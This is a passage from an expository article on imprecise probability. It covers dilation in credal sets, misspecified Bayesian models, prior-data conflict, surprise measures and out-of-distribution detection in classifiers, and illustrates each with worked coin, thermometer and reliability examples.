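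Dilation concerns one event, while a related effect called distention concerns disagreement across the whole set of probability functions. The disagreement between two functions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, and the disagreement across the set is the largest such difference for any pair. The set distends if the disagreement across it rises whichever result occurs.

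Suppose a credal set has two members, which give four diseases these probabilities:

| | Disease A | Disease B | Disease C | Disease D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Second member | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |

At first the members differ by at most 20 points. A test then shows whether the disease is one of A and B or one of C and D. If it is A or B, they give disease A 25% and 50%, a difference of 25 points. If it is C or D, they give disease C 17% and 38%, a difference of 21 points. Their disagreement grows either way, yet the test does not dilate any event. Conversely, the coin toss dilates without distending. With p between 30% and 70%, the members already differed by 40 points about the fight, and they never differ by more afterwards. In that sense the toss only carries an existing disagreement about the fight over to the prediction.

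### Paying not to see the coin

The practical objection to dilation is that it can make a reasoner avoid free evidence. By Good's theorem, an expected-utility maximizer with a single probability never has reason to do this. In *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, Pedersen and Wheeler work through a bet that fits the coin example. The reasoner wins $1 if the prediction is correct and loses $1 if it is wrong, but can pay 50 cents to get out of the bet. The boxer's chances lie between 10% and 90%.

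With a credal set, an option has a range of expected payoffs, so the reasoner needs a further rule for choosing. One common rule, Γ-maximin, picks the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest. Before the toss, the bet has an expected payoff of exactly zero, which is better than paying 50 cents to get out, so the reasoner keeps it. After the toss, the probability of a correct prediction ranges from 10% to 90%, and the bet's lowest expected payoff is a loss of 80 cents, so the reasoner pays the 50 cents.

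The reasoner can foresee that looking at the coin leads to a certain loss of 50 cents, while choosing without looking is worth zero, so it makes sense to pay any amount under 50 cents not to see the coin. The problem arises because the later choice conflicts with the earlier plan. Someone who could make a binding promise to keep the bet would lose nothing by looking.

Dilation alone does not produce this behavior. If the boxer's chances lie between 30% and 70%, the bet's lowest expected payoff after the toss is a loss of 40 cents. That is still better than paying 50 cents, so the reasoner keeps the bet and has no reason to avoid the coin.

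Whether the coin does harm also depends on the decision rule. Under E-admissibility, a reasoner may choose any option that is best according to at least one member of the set. After heads, keeping the bet is best if p is above 25% and getting out is best if p is below 25%, so both are allowed. According to Pedersen and Wheeler, a reasoner following this rule may sometimes refuse free evidence but never has to. If the reasoner also breaks ties by using the least informative member, here p = 50%, the reasoner always keeps the bet and the coin does no harm. Seidenfeld responds by rejecting Γ-maximin and keeping dilation.

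That does not satisfy everyone, because dilation also conflicts with the principle that a reasoner should not accept a bet now if every possible result would lead them to reject it even with a small bonus added. Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that they disagree about this, and that Wasserman finds the violation unacceptable. They also note that Weichselberger and Pöhlmann encountered dilation in work on expert systems and suggested not gathering the information that causes it.

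### Whether the wider range is a mistake

Defenders of credal sets reply that the wider range reflects ignorance that was there all along. In a comment published with Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, the statistician Constantinos Goutis argued that the reasoner never knew much about the event and the result taken together. This ignorance isn't visible in the precise 50% before the result comes in. In the coin example, the ignorance is about the fight, and it cancels out only while the coin might land either way.

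This reply is convincing for the coin example because the alternative leads to a contradiction. Once the coin lands heads, "the prediction is correct" and "the boxer wins" are the same event, so a reasoner who keeps the first at 50% and the second at 0–100% gives one event two different ranges. To avoid both the contradiction and dilation, they would have to set the boxer's chance of winning at 50%, even though the coin toss is not evidence about the fight.

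Now suppose a witness who saw both the toss and the fight reveals only that the prediction was correct. Under each member of the set, the probability that the coin landed heads is now p, so the reasoner's probability for heads widens from 50% to the whole range between 0 and 100%. The philosopher Roger White considers a case of this kind a decisive counterexample to credal sets. We know the coin is fair and know nothing about the fight, so it seems absurd that learning the prediction was correct should change our probability for heads.

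James Joyce, another philosopher, replies that the news is highly relevant to the coin even for someone ignorant of the fight. If we know that the boxer is 90% likely to win, hearing that the prediction was correct should make us 90% confident of heads, and nobody finds that strange. If we don't know the boxer's chances, the news still bears on the coin, but we don't know in which direction or how strongly, and a range expresses this. White's preferred answer of 50% follows only if p is exactly 50%, which assumes the fight is even when we know nothing about it.

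Pedersen and Wheeler think that White and Joyce are each half right. They argue that the most striking examples rely on confusing two kinds of independence. Two events are *stochastically independent* if they are independent under every probability function in the set, and then neither can dilate the other. One event is *epistemically irrelevant* to another if learning about it leaves the other's range unchanged. The two notions are equivalent for a single probability but can differ for a credal set, where irrelevance can hold in one direction only.

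The first part of this diagnosis fits the example well. The coin is stochastically independent of the fight, but it is independent of the *correctness of the prediction* only for the member with p = 0.5. Anyone who finds the dilation mysterious has probably assumed that the second pair is independent because the first is.

Pedersen and Wheeler go further and argue that a reasoner may consistently treat the witness's news as irrelevant to the coin, while letting the coin dilate the probability of a correct prediction. This is more doubtful. Every member of the set gives both heads and a correct prediction a probability of 50%, so for every member

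P(heads | correct) = 2 × P(heads and correct) = P(correct | heads)

If the reasoner updates each member of a single set, the two ranges must therefore be identical. Pedersen and Wheeler get different ranges by constructing a different set of joint probabilities for each direction. Their approach is coherent, but it changes how credal sets work and doesn't show that ordinary updating gives the answer White wants.

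They also offer a betting test. The reasoner guesses heads or tails, and money changes hands only when the coin agrees with a second coin of unknown bias. A reasoner who guesses by flipping another fair coin breaks even on average whatever the bias is, so on average staying at 50% loses no money. But random guessing would also break even if the second coin were known to land heads 90% of the time, although the right degree of belief in heads would then plainly be 90%. The test shows that randomizing protects against a clever opponent, but it shows little about what to believe.

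There is less disagreement about cases where two events might influence each other in unknown ways. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, then secretly arranges a second coin to match or oppose it. If each face of the second coin is equally likely overall, we start at 50% for heads on the second coin. Once we see the first coin, the second depends only on the secret arrangement, which we don't know. Pedersen and Wheeler regard dilation to 0–100% as reasonable here, and suggest treating it as a warning of a possible connection worth investigating.

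### Changing the rule or the set

*Uncertainty, Learning and the 'Problem' of Dilation* (Bradley and Steele, 2013) examines two ways to try to remove dilation, if it is a problem. One is to change the rule for updating, and the other is to allow only credal sets that cannot dilate.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg took the first approach, always using the most precise estimate available. In the coin example, this keeps the chance that the prediction is correct at 50% after the toss, but by then the prediction is correct exactly when one particular fighter wins. Kyburg's policy also conflicts with Bayesian updating, as he recognized.

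Gong and Meng compare the generalized Bayes rule with two others. One is Dempster's rule, which divides the highest probability of "A and B" by the highest probability of B:

highest P(A | B) = max P(A and B) / max P(B)

The lowest probability of A is 1 minus the highest probability of "not A". The generalized Bayes rule uses the one member that makes the whole fraction largest, while Dempster's rule may take the top and bottom of the fraction from different members.

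This makes no difference in the original example. Heads has a probability of 50% under every member, so the denominator is always the same. With p between 30% and 70%, Dempster's rule gives 0.35 / 0.5 = 70% as the highest probability and 30% as the lowest, as before.

The rules give different answers if the reasoner drops the assumption that the coin and the fight are independent, and then hears that the prediction was correct. The probability of a correct prediction can now be anything from 0 to 100%. The probability that the coin lands heads and the boxer wins is at most 50%, because the probability of heads is 50%. Dempster's rule divides the second maximum by the first, so the highest probability of heads is 0.5 / 1 = 50%. Similar reasoning gives a lowest probability of 50%. This is the answer White wanted for the coin. But the boxer's chances also become exactly 50%, although the reasoner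 knew nothing about the fight and has heard only that its result agreed with the coin. The generalized Bayes rule leaves the boxer's chances at 0–100% and widens the range for heads to 0–100% as well.

Gong and Meng's third rule, the Geometric rule, can contradict Dempster's, with one widening a range that the other narrows. Gong and Meng conclude that each rule adds assumptions that the credal set leaves open, so choosing one takes judgment about the case. Caprio, Chen and colleagues likewise write in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2026) that no single operation deserves to be called "the" update of a credal set.

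Restricting the set is even more demanding. Dilation can occur even if all members agree about which fighter is stronger, as in the 60–90% row. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that if any event has an imprecise probability, adding independent coins always makes dilation possible. In the 60–90% row, if a second, independent coin lands heads two-thirds of the time, the probability that the boxer wins *and* this coin lands heads is between 40% and 60%. If heads on the fair coin counts as a prediction that both will happen, and tails as a prediction that they won't, the probability that the prediction is correct starts at exactly 50% and dilates to 40–60% after either face.

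Some sets of distributions are immune to dilation as long as nobody adds fair coins to the problem. Wasserman and Seidenfeld identify the only immune family among sets around the uniform distribution on an interval. Each set in this family contains every distribution whose highest density is at most a fixed multiple of its lowest. Immunity here depends on the set's shape, not its size. But a reasoner who wants immunity and also believes in fair coins has to give every event a single probability, which means giving up credal sets.

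Both responses to the coin example have drawbacks. Credal sets can still be defended there, but their users have to accept that a probability may be precise only until they learn more, and they need a decision rule that does not leave them worse off for learning it.

### Neural networks that output credal sets

Several kinds of neural network now produce ranges of probabilities. The simplest method is to train several networks and take the lowest and highest probability they give each label. *Credal deep ensembles* instead train each network to predict the bounds directly. In *Credal Bayesian deep learning*, Caprio and colleagues start with a finite set of priors and likelihoods and apply Bayes' rule to each combination. Researchers have also prompted language models to state a lower and an upper probability in words.

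*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) builds a credal set from five versions of one language model. The versions share underlying weights, but each has its own adapter, a small set of additional weights. The researchers trained the adapters on the same task with different settings and different random samples of the data. An answer's lower probability is the smallest that any adapter gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative. Otherwise it returns all the answers it can't rule out.

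The researchers tested the system with three base models of seven to nine billion weights. On questions about a passage of text, it committed to an answer for 31–48% of prompts, depending on the base model, but for only 4–8% when the researchers replaced the passage with a wrong one. On multiple-choice science questions, replacing a supporting fact lowered commitment from 87–92% to 65–71%. The system therefore becomes more cautious when its evidence is bad, without anyone setting a confidence threshold.

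Manchingal and colleagues compared a good passage with a bad one. This doesn't test for dilation, which requires *every* possible result of an inquiry to widen the range. Disagreement among the adapters is also only part of the reason commitment falls. With a wrong passage, each adapter also spreads its probability over many answers that the system never writes out, and the system adds all of this unexplored probability to the upper bound of every answer it is considering.

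The width of the range also depends on how the researchers built the set. Adding adapters can widen the range but never narrow it, so ranges from before and after new evidence are comparable only if they come from the same adapters. Because the adapters share a base model, they can all repeat its mistakes.

A proper test would give a system the coin example, or a less familiar problem with the same structure, and record each adapter's probability before the toss, after heads and after tails. It would need to check the adapters individually because they compute a new answer from a longer prompt instead of applying Bayes' rule to the new evidence. An adapter that moves from 50% to 30% after heads should move to 70% after tails. If it moved to 30% in both cases, a wider range would indicate inconsistent adapters, not dilation. Manchingal and colleagues' main experiments don't include such a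 test with successive evidence, and neither they nor Caprio and colleagues mention one when reviewing earlier work on credal networks, so the question appears to be open.

The answer would matter for systems that can decline to respond. Suppose a contestant wins a prize if the coin's prediction is correct, and otherwise has a 20% chance of winning it in a lottery. If the boxer's chances are between 30% and 70%, the probability that the contestant gets the prize is exactly 60% before the toss and 44–76% after either face. Asked whether the contestant will get the prize, a system with Manchingal and colleagues' rule would answer "yes" before the toss but decline to answer after seeing the coin, whichever way it landed. They also describe a version for cases where errors have a known penalty, which is a form of Γ-maximin. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, an agent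 that planned ahead with this version would prefer not to see the coin, because answering "yes" beforehand has a positive expected score and declining scores zero. Yet according to every member of its credal set, an agent that looked and always answered "yes" would be right 60% of the time.

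## Surprising data and a wrong model

In most of the examples so far, the truth was among the possibilities the reasoner considered. When it is not, the reasoner's model is misspecified, and more data can make them certain of something false.

Suppose a reasoner believes that a coin lands heads either 30% or 60% of the time and considers the two equally likely. The coin is actually fair, and it lands heads in 50 of 100 tosses. Each head is twice as probable under the 60% hypothesis as under the 30% one, so it doubles the odds for 60%. Each tail multiplies those odds by 0.4/0.7. The final odds are

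(0.6 / 0.3)^50 × (0.4 / 0.7)^50 ≈ 794

The reasoner is now sure, at odds of about 800 to 1, that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Its entropy about which hypothesis is true has fallen from 1 bit to 0.01, but its predictions have become worse. Before the first toss, it gave heads a probability of 45%, which was five percentage points too low. Now it gives heads 60%, ten points too high.

### Berk's theorem

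The reasoner applied Bayes' rule correctly, and the same thing happens with other misspecified models. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions belief ends up confined to the hypotheses closest to the truth. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of bits by which an observation favors the truth over the hypothesis:

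D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y) / q(y))

Here p(y) is the true probability of outcome y, and q(y) is its probability under the hypothesis. For a fair coin, the divergence is 0.029 bits for the 60% hypothesis and 0.126 bits for the 30% one. Each toss therefore moves the odds toward the 60% hypothesis by 0.096 bits on average, which over 100 tosses gives the factor of about 800.

The closest hypothesis can still be very poor. A reasoner who considered only 1% and 5% as possible chances of heads would become certain that a fair coin lands heads 5% of the time. A richer model does not necessarily help. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends the result to models with infinitely many parameters, where belief again concentrates around the closest available distribution.

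If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, belief may never settle. Berk gave one example of this, and coin tossing is another. Suppose the two hypotheses are that a coin lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds for 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A run of 100 tosses with 55 heads gives odds of 58 to 1 for 60%, and more than a third of 100-toss runs are at least this lopsided in either direction. As the tosses continue, the reasoner is almost certain of one hypothesis most of the time, but which one keeps changing.

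### Models that ignore surprise

A model can also be too confident after surprising data because of how it combines the data with the prior. Suppose an engineer expects the water in a tank to be at 20 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and takes a reading from a thermometer whose errors also have a standard deviation of 1 degree. If both distributions are normal, the variance after n readings is

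1 / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the prior and σ that of the errors. After one reading the engineer's standard deviation is therefore 0.71 degrees, whether the thermometer showed 21 degrees or 40. A reading of 40 leaves the engineer confident that the water is at about 30 degrees, which is far from both the prior and the reading.

Statisticians have studied alternatives for about 50 years, according to the review *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012). A heavy-tailed distribution gives extreme values much more probability than a normal one does. Under the Cauchy distribution, for instance, half of the thermometer's errors could be smaller than 1 degree while one in 31 exceeded 20 degrees. The table compares the engineer's estimates and their standard deviations under the two assumptions about errors, with a normal prior in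 both columns.

| Reading | Normal errors | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 21 °C | 20.5 ± 0.71 | 20.4 ± 0.78 |
| 23 °C | 21.5 ± 0.71 | 20.7 ± 1.06 |
| 40 °C | 30.0 ± 0.71 | 20.1 ± 1.00 |

With Cauchy errors, a reading of 23 degrees leaves the engineer slightly less certain than before, while a reading of 40 has almost no effect because the engineer concludes that the thermometer was wrong. But this depends on which distribution has the heavy tail. If the prior were Cauchy and the errors normal, the same reading would lead the engineer to discard the prior and conclude that the water was at 39.9 degrees. The engineer would seriously doubt which source to believe only if both the prior and the errors were Cauchy. The posterior would then have two equal peaks, near 20 and 40 degrees, and a standard deviation of about 10.

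Even a heavy-tailed model may not remove an outlier's influence completely. *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression* (2022) shows that in a common regression model with heavy-tailed errors, an extreme outlier no longer shifts the fitted line but still raises the estimate of how noisy the data are. O'Hagan and Pericchi note that the proofs do not yet cover models as complex as those in routine use.

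Counts of successes and failures raise the same problem. *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (Walter, Aslett and Coolen, 2016) describes an engineer who expects 75% of components to work and gives this expectation the weight of eight observations. If 12 of 16 tested components work, the estimate stays at 75%. If none work, it falls to 25%. The standard deviation falls from 14 percentage points to 9 in both cases, and Walter and colleagues call the result in the second case "a false sense of certainty". A single failure can raise the variance in this type of model, as it did for the machine that had worked eight times in a row, but only because the variance is larger when the estimate is nearer 50%. The model does not otherwise adjust for prior-data conflict, meaning data that the prior made very improbable.

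*Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems Under Prior-Data Conflict* (Walter and Coolen, 2016) describes an engineer who expects components to last nine weeks on average, but sees two fail after one week and two weeks. The engineer's estimate falls to 6.4 weeks, and they become more confident in it than they were in the original nine. Someone who expected seven weeks and saw two components fail after six and seven weeks would end up with almost the same beliefs.

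### Varying the strength of the prior

Walter, Augustin and Coolen (2011), in *On Prior-Data Conflict in Predictive Bernoulli Inferences*, examine a remedy that goes back to the statistician Peter Walley. It applies the generalized Bayes rule to a set of priors that differ in their mean and also in their strength, which is the number of imaginary earlier trials that the prior counts for. With mean y and strength m, the probability of success after s successes in n trials is

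(m y + s) / (m + n)

If the mean runs from y₁ to y₂ and the strength from m₁ to m₂, the width of the resulting range is

m₂(y₂ − y₁) / (m₂ + n) + d × n(m₂ − m₁) / ((m₁ + n)(m₂ + n))

as Walter and Coolen (2016) show in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*. Here d is the distance from the observed success rate to the nearest prior mean, and it is zero if the observed rate lies within the prior range. The first term shrinks as trials accumulate, whatever their results. The second adds width when the data and the prior disagree, but it vanishes if every prior has the same strength.

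Suppose the prior mean is between 0.8 and 0.9, the strength is between 2 and 10, and there are five trials.

| Successes | Strength from 2 to 10 | Strength fixed at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Four of five | 0.80–0.87 | 0.80–0.87 |
| None of five | 0.23–0.60 | 0.53–0.60 |

With the strength fixed at 10, the width is 0.067 either way. When the strength can vary, five failures widen the range from 0.10 to 0.37, because the data shift a weak prior much more than a strong one. The reasoner was already unsure how far to trust the prior, but this matters only when the data contradict it. Over a longer run of failures, the range is widest after the fourth, at 0.38, then narrows to 0.32 after ten and 0.07 after 100, when there is enough data to outweigh even the strongest prior in the set.

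This method produces false alarms. A single trial has a success rate of either 0 or 1, so it always falls outside a prior range of 0.8 to 0.9. One success moves the range to 0.82–0.93, and one failure moves it to 0.53–0.82. Both ranges are wider than the prior one, but neither contains it, so this isn't dilation. Walter, Augustin and Coolen also consider it too strict to treat seven successes in ten trials as a conflict when the prior mean is 0.6. A process with a true success rate of 60% produces seven or more successes in ten trials 38% of the time.

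Another difficulty is that a stronger prior keeps the range wider, even when the data agree with it and its greater influence on the estimate should mean more confidence. Walter, Augustin and Coolen therefore propose an alternative that computes one range with the prior information and one with almost none, then reports a range that covers both. Suppose the prior information is worth eight successes in ten trials. The reported range is then 0.67–0.83 after four successes in five new trials, and 0–0.56 after no successes. But the model without prior information also gives 0.67–0.83 after four successes, so the range is no narrower when the prior and data agree. The researchers can correct this by guaranteeing the prior a minimum influence. Any method that reacts to conflict is also likely to need more data to guarantee a narrow range in advance.

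*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) uses sets of priors in a safety check for underwater robots. During a mission, the robot updates a range for each probability of moving between normal and unsafe states. A widening range is a sign that the data conflict with what engineers expected. The robot can then restart with different control rules or abandon the mission.

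Varying the prior does not fix every wrong model. The formulas above still assume that the trials are independent and that the success rate never changes. If a machine works on every second attempt, the formulas lead to near certainty that it works at random half the time.

### Checking the model's predictions

A predictive check can catch this kind of error by comparing the real data with the data the model would probably produce. For the fair coin, the favored hypothesis of 60% heads predicts about 60 heads in 100 tosses, and it produces 50 or fewer only 2.7% of the time. A result of 50 heads is therefore suspicious but not conclusive, even though the odds for 60% over 30% are already 800 to 1. If 1,000 tosses give 500 heads, the probability of a result that low under the 60% hypothesis is about one in ten billion. The odds can't reveal this poor fit because they only compare the two hypotheses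 with each other.

The reasoner has to decide how improbable the data must be before they reject the model. If they reject it whenever the data fall in the least probable 5%, they will reject a correct model one time in 20. With 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 64%. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but leaves more wrong models undetected.

A check also detects only the kinds of error it tests for. If a machine works on every second attempt, a reasoner might wrongly model its results as random with a 50% success rate. In 100 attempts the machine succeeds 50 times, which matches the model's average. But it switches between success and failure 99 times, while the model predicts about 50 switches. Counting successes can't reveal the error if the reasoner used that count to estimate the success rate, because the fitted model will reproduce the count.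 Counting switches can reveal the error, but a failed check does not supply a better model.

### Adding a catch-all hypothesis

Another option is to reserve some probability for hypotheses that nobody has thought of. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who tests restaurant dishes for salmonella. The inspector assumes that 1% of dishes are infected if the kitchen takes precautions and 20% if it does not. Five dishes out of five test positive. If the inspector started with even odds, Bayes' rule now gives odds of 3.2 million to 1 that the kitchen is careless. But even a careless kitchen would produce five positives only once in 3,125 times. The inspector then thinks of a third possibility, that the test strips are contaminated and always show positive. If the inspector had given this possibility a probability of 1% at the start,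 its probability would now be 98%.

The inspector can include contaminated strips in the calculation because they know what such strips would do. Including an unknown alternative is much harder. In a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in *G.A. Barnard* (2014), the statistician Leonard Savage suggested completing any list of hypotheses with "something else". George Barnard, another statistician, asked how probable heads would be if "something else" were true. Without that probability, nobody can use Bayes' rule to work out whether the data favor "something else".

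In the coin example, the result depends heavily on what "something else" means. Suppose the reasoner gives it a probability of 1% and divides the rest equally between a 30% and a 60% chance of heads. Getting 50 heads in 100 tosses raises the probability of "something else" to 13% if it means a fair coin, but only to 2% if it means that every bias is equally likely.

Dennis Lindley replied to Barnard that all probabilities are conditional. The reasoner can report probabilities that assume the list of hypotheses is complete and add a new hypothesis when someone proposes one. Barnard objected that a probability of one-third from one list then isn't comparable with one-third from another. Egon Pearson, also in the discussion, suggested that people start out knowing their probabilities are conditional and forget it when they reach the answer. Someone could easily make this mistake in the coin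 example, where "800 to 1 for 60%" is correct only if 30% and 60% are the only possibilities.

Wenmackers and Romeijn develop a formal version of Lindley's approach. Their catch-all contains every probability distribution that the named hypotheses leave out. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, it receives probability from the catch-all, and the odds among the old hypotheses stay the same. This lets the inspector count the five positive tests in favor of a theory the inspector thought of only after the tests. However, *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that the scheme loses a standard guarantee of Bayesian learning, that beliefs eventually converge on the true hypothesis. The paper offers a modified scheme that keeps a version of the guarantee.

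### Weakening the likelihood

A reasoner who distrusts the model can also give each observation less weight by raising its likelihood to a power below one. With a power of 0.1, the 100 tosses count as only ten, and the odds for 60% are about 2 to 1 instead of 800 to 1. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) proposes this kind of fix for linear regression, where ordinary Bayesian updating can fail to settle on even the closest hypothesis.

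But a fixed power only delays false certainty. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the odds are back at 800 to 1. A fixed power also slows learning when the model is right, since a reasoner who uses a power of 0.1 needs ten times as many tosses to recognize a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues argue in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) that certainty should depend on how well the model predicts. Their example comes from cosmology, where the standard model predicts one rate of expansion for the universe and measurements show another. More of the same measurements would make an ordinary posterior more concentrated, even though they would not make scientists more confident in the model.

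Their method changes what the weights on the hypotheses optimize. Write Q(θ) for the weight on hypothesis θ and p_θ(x) for the probability it gives to observation x. Leaving aside a term that keeps the weights near the prior and fades as data accumulate, Bayes' rule chooses weights that maximize

Σ_x Σ_θ Q(θ) log p_θ(x)

and the new method chooses weights that maximize

Σ_x log Σ_θ Q(θ) p_θ(x)

The first expression scores each hypothesis separately, so the best choice is to put all the weight on the best hypothesis. The second scores the combined prediction, which may be better than any one hypothesis's prediction. In the coin example, the weights approach two-thirds on the 60% hypothesis and one-third on the 30% hypothesis, because that mixture predicts heads exactly half the time, and they stay there however many tosses follow. If the coin really landed heads 60% of the time, all the weight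 would move to the 60% hypothesis.

*Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) tests the predictive method on a model of a nuclear reaction. Past estimates of one parameter, which describes the surface of the nucleus, often lie between 0.6 and 0.8 femtometers. Ordinary Bayesian updating concentrates near 0.6 and gives substantial probability to values below 0.6. The predictive method's uncertainty closely matches the range from 0.6 to 0.8.

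The new weights differ in meaning from ordinary probabilities, however. The two-thirds weight on 60% is roughly the share of the data that this hypothesis explains best, but someone who knew the coin was fair would give the hypothesis a probability of zero. McLatchie and colleagues also note that no simple rule updates the weights from one observation to the next. If no mixture of the hypotheses matches the truth, the predictions will generally not be calibrated.

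### Measuring surprise

A system that learns continuously needs a quick signal that something is wrong. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reviews such signals, starting with Shannon surprise, which is −log₂ of the probability the system gave to the observation. It is high for any improbable event, even if the system can learn nothing from it. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, every landing point is very improbable, but none is a reason to doubt the model.

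Bayesian surprise instead measures how far the system's beliefs after an observation diverge from its beliefs before it. This avoids the dartboard problem, but Wang and colleagues note that it makes the system "stubborn". As data accumulate, each new observation moves beliefs less, so the system registers little surprise when it is most confident.

In *Balancing New Against Old Information*, Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016) designed a measure called confidence-corrected surprise. It compares the system's current beliefs with those of an observer who started with no opinion and has seen only the new observation. When an improbable event occurs, the measure is higher the more firmly the system holds its beliefs. The system can use it to decide how much weight to give new data over old.

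The table shows these measures, in bits, for two beliefs about a machine. Both give the next trial a 90% chance of success, but one, Beta(9, 1), has the weight of 10 observations, and the other, Beta(900, 100), has the weight of 1,000.

| | Weight of 10 | Weight of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon surprise at a failure | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Bayesian surprise at a failure | 0.54 | 0.006 |
| Confidence-corrected surprise at a failure | 5.0 | 7.0 |
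| Confidence-corrected surprise at a success | 1.0 | 3.8 |

Shannon surprise does not depend on the weight of the belief, and Bayesian surprise almost disappears when the weight is large. Confidence-corrected surprise rises with the weight, but the last row shows that it does so even for a success, which the system expected. A fixed alarm threshold would therefore produce more false alarms as the system gained experience. Designers would have to compare each value with what is normal for a belief of that weight.

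The measure also depends on how the designer defines a naive observer, as does Bayes factor surprise, which divides the naive observer's probability for the event by the system's. If the naive observer considers success and failure equally likely, a failure scores 0.5/0.1 = 5 for both beliefs in the table. If the naive observer expects 20% of trials to fail, the same failure scores 0.2/0.1 = 2.

Wang and colleagues object that all these measures assess each observation separately, while a wrong model may be detectable only from a long series of unremarkable observations. Each toss of the fair coin is unsurprising under the 60% hypothesis, and only the total over many tosses is suspicious. Their measure tracks how much information a system's inputs carry about its outputs as observations accumulate, and it can signal both stalled learning and a change in what is being observed. In a simulated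 pollution-mapping task, a system that used this measure to decide where to sample next predicted pollution more accurately than systems that used the older measures.

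## Experiments on classifiers shown unfamiliar inputs

A system needs a probability for an observation to work out how surprising it is. An ordinary image classifier assigns probabilities only to its labels, not to the pictures it receives. A network trained to tell cats from dogs must divide its probability between those two labels even if the picture shows an airplane. Developers who want a warning in such cases have to derive it from the network's other calculations or train another model to provide it.

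### Five warning signals

Valdenegro-Toro describes the task as a choice between two classes, familiar and out-of-distribution. A detector computes a score for each input and rejects the input if the score passes a threshold. The table lists five common scores.

| Signal | Formula | Value that suggests an unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability | max_c p_c | Low |
| Entropy | −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c | High |
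| Feature distance | min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z − μ_c) | High |
| Ensemble disagreement | H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) | High |
| Likelihood | log q(x) | Low |

Here p_c is the probability the network gives to label c, and z is the list of numbers (features) the network computes just before its output layer. Feature distance, also known as Mahalanobis distance, measures how far z is from μ_c, the average features of the training pictures with label c, and takes the smallest value across labels. The matrix V records how features vary among training pictures with the same label, so a deviation counts for less in a direction where those pictures differ widely.

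An ensemble consists of M separately trained networks. Its disagreement is the entropy of their average prediction p̄ minus the average of their individual entropies. This is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, with the networks used in place of the possible processes. Suppose one network gives "cat" 90% and another gives it 10%. Their average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, so their disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both networks instead give "cat" 50%, the entropy of their average prediction is still 1 bit, but their disagreement is zero.

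The last score needs a generative model, which learns how probable the pictures themselves are. Its probability density for picture x is q(x).

Researchers test a detector on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means familiar inputs tend to get the more suspicious scores. Since a user has to pick one threshold, researchers also report the fraction of unfamiliar inputs a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

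### Li and colleagues' objection

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that better formulas will not make scores such as feature distance and entropy reliable. A detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Feature distance instead measures whether the network represents the input in an unusual way, and entropy measures how uncertain the network is about which of its labels applies. Unfamiliar inputs often have both properties, but nothing in the training ensures this, because the network is trained only to separate its own classes from one another, not from everything else.

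Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The network labeled 95% of its test pictures correctly. The researchers then showed it pictures of dogs. Training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. Using feature distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

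Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labeled dogs as trucks with nearly the same confidence as it had for real trucks. No formula that uses only the output probabilities can separate two groups whose output probabilities match.

Small networks with two or three classes might be unusually easy to fool, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each network they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned to tell familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones using the features of both. A normal detector never gets examples of what it will have to detect, so the oracle's score on new pictures estimates the best any method could do with those features. On the harder sets of unfamiliar pictures, even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups. They call the remaining error irreducible, although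 a nonlinear oracle might separate the groups better using the same features.

Feature distance fell well short of the oracle because it counts every direction in which features vary, and most directions are irrelevant to any particular kind of unfamiliar picture. When the researchers used the unfamiliar pictures to decide which directions to keep, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one network, the directions that helped detect one set of unfamiliar pictures made detection worse on the others, so a developer who doesn't know which kind will appear cannot choose the directions in advance.

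Scores based on output probabilities can make familiar inputs look unfamiliar and unfamiliar inputs look familiar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network rightly spreads probability across several labels even though the photograph is familiar. The AUROC for telling such photographs from unfamiliar ones was only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which no ImageNet category covers, as about familiar photographs.

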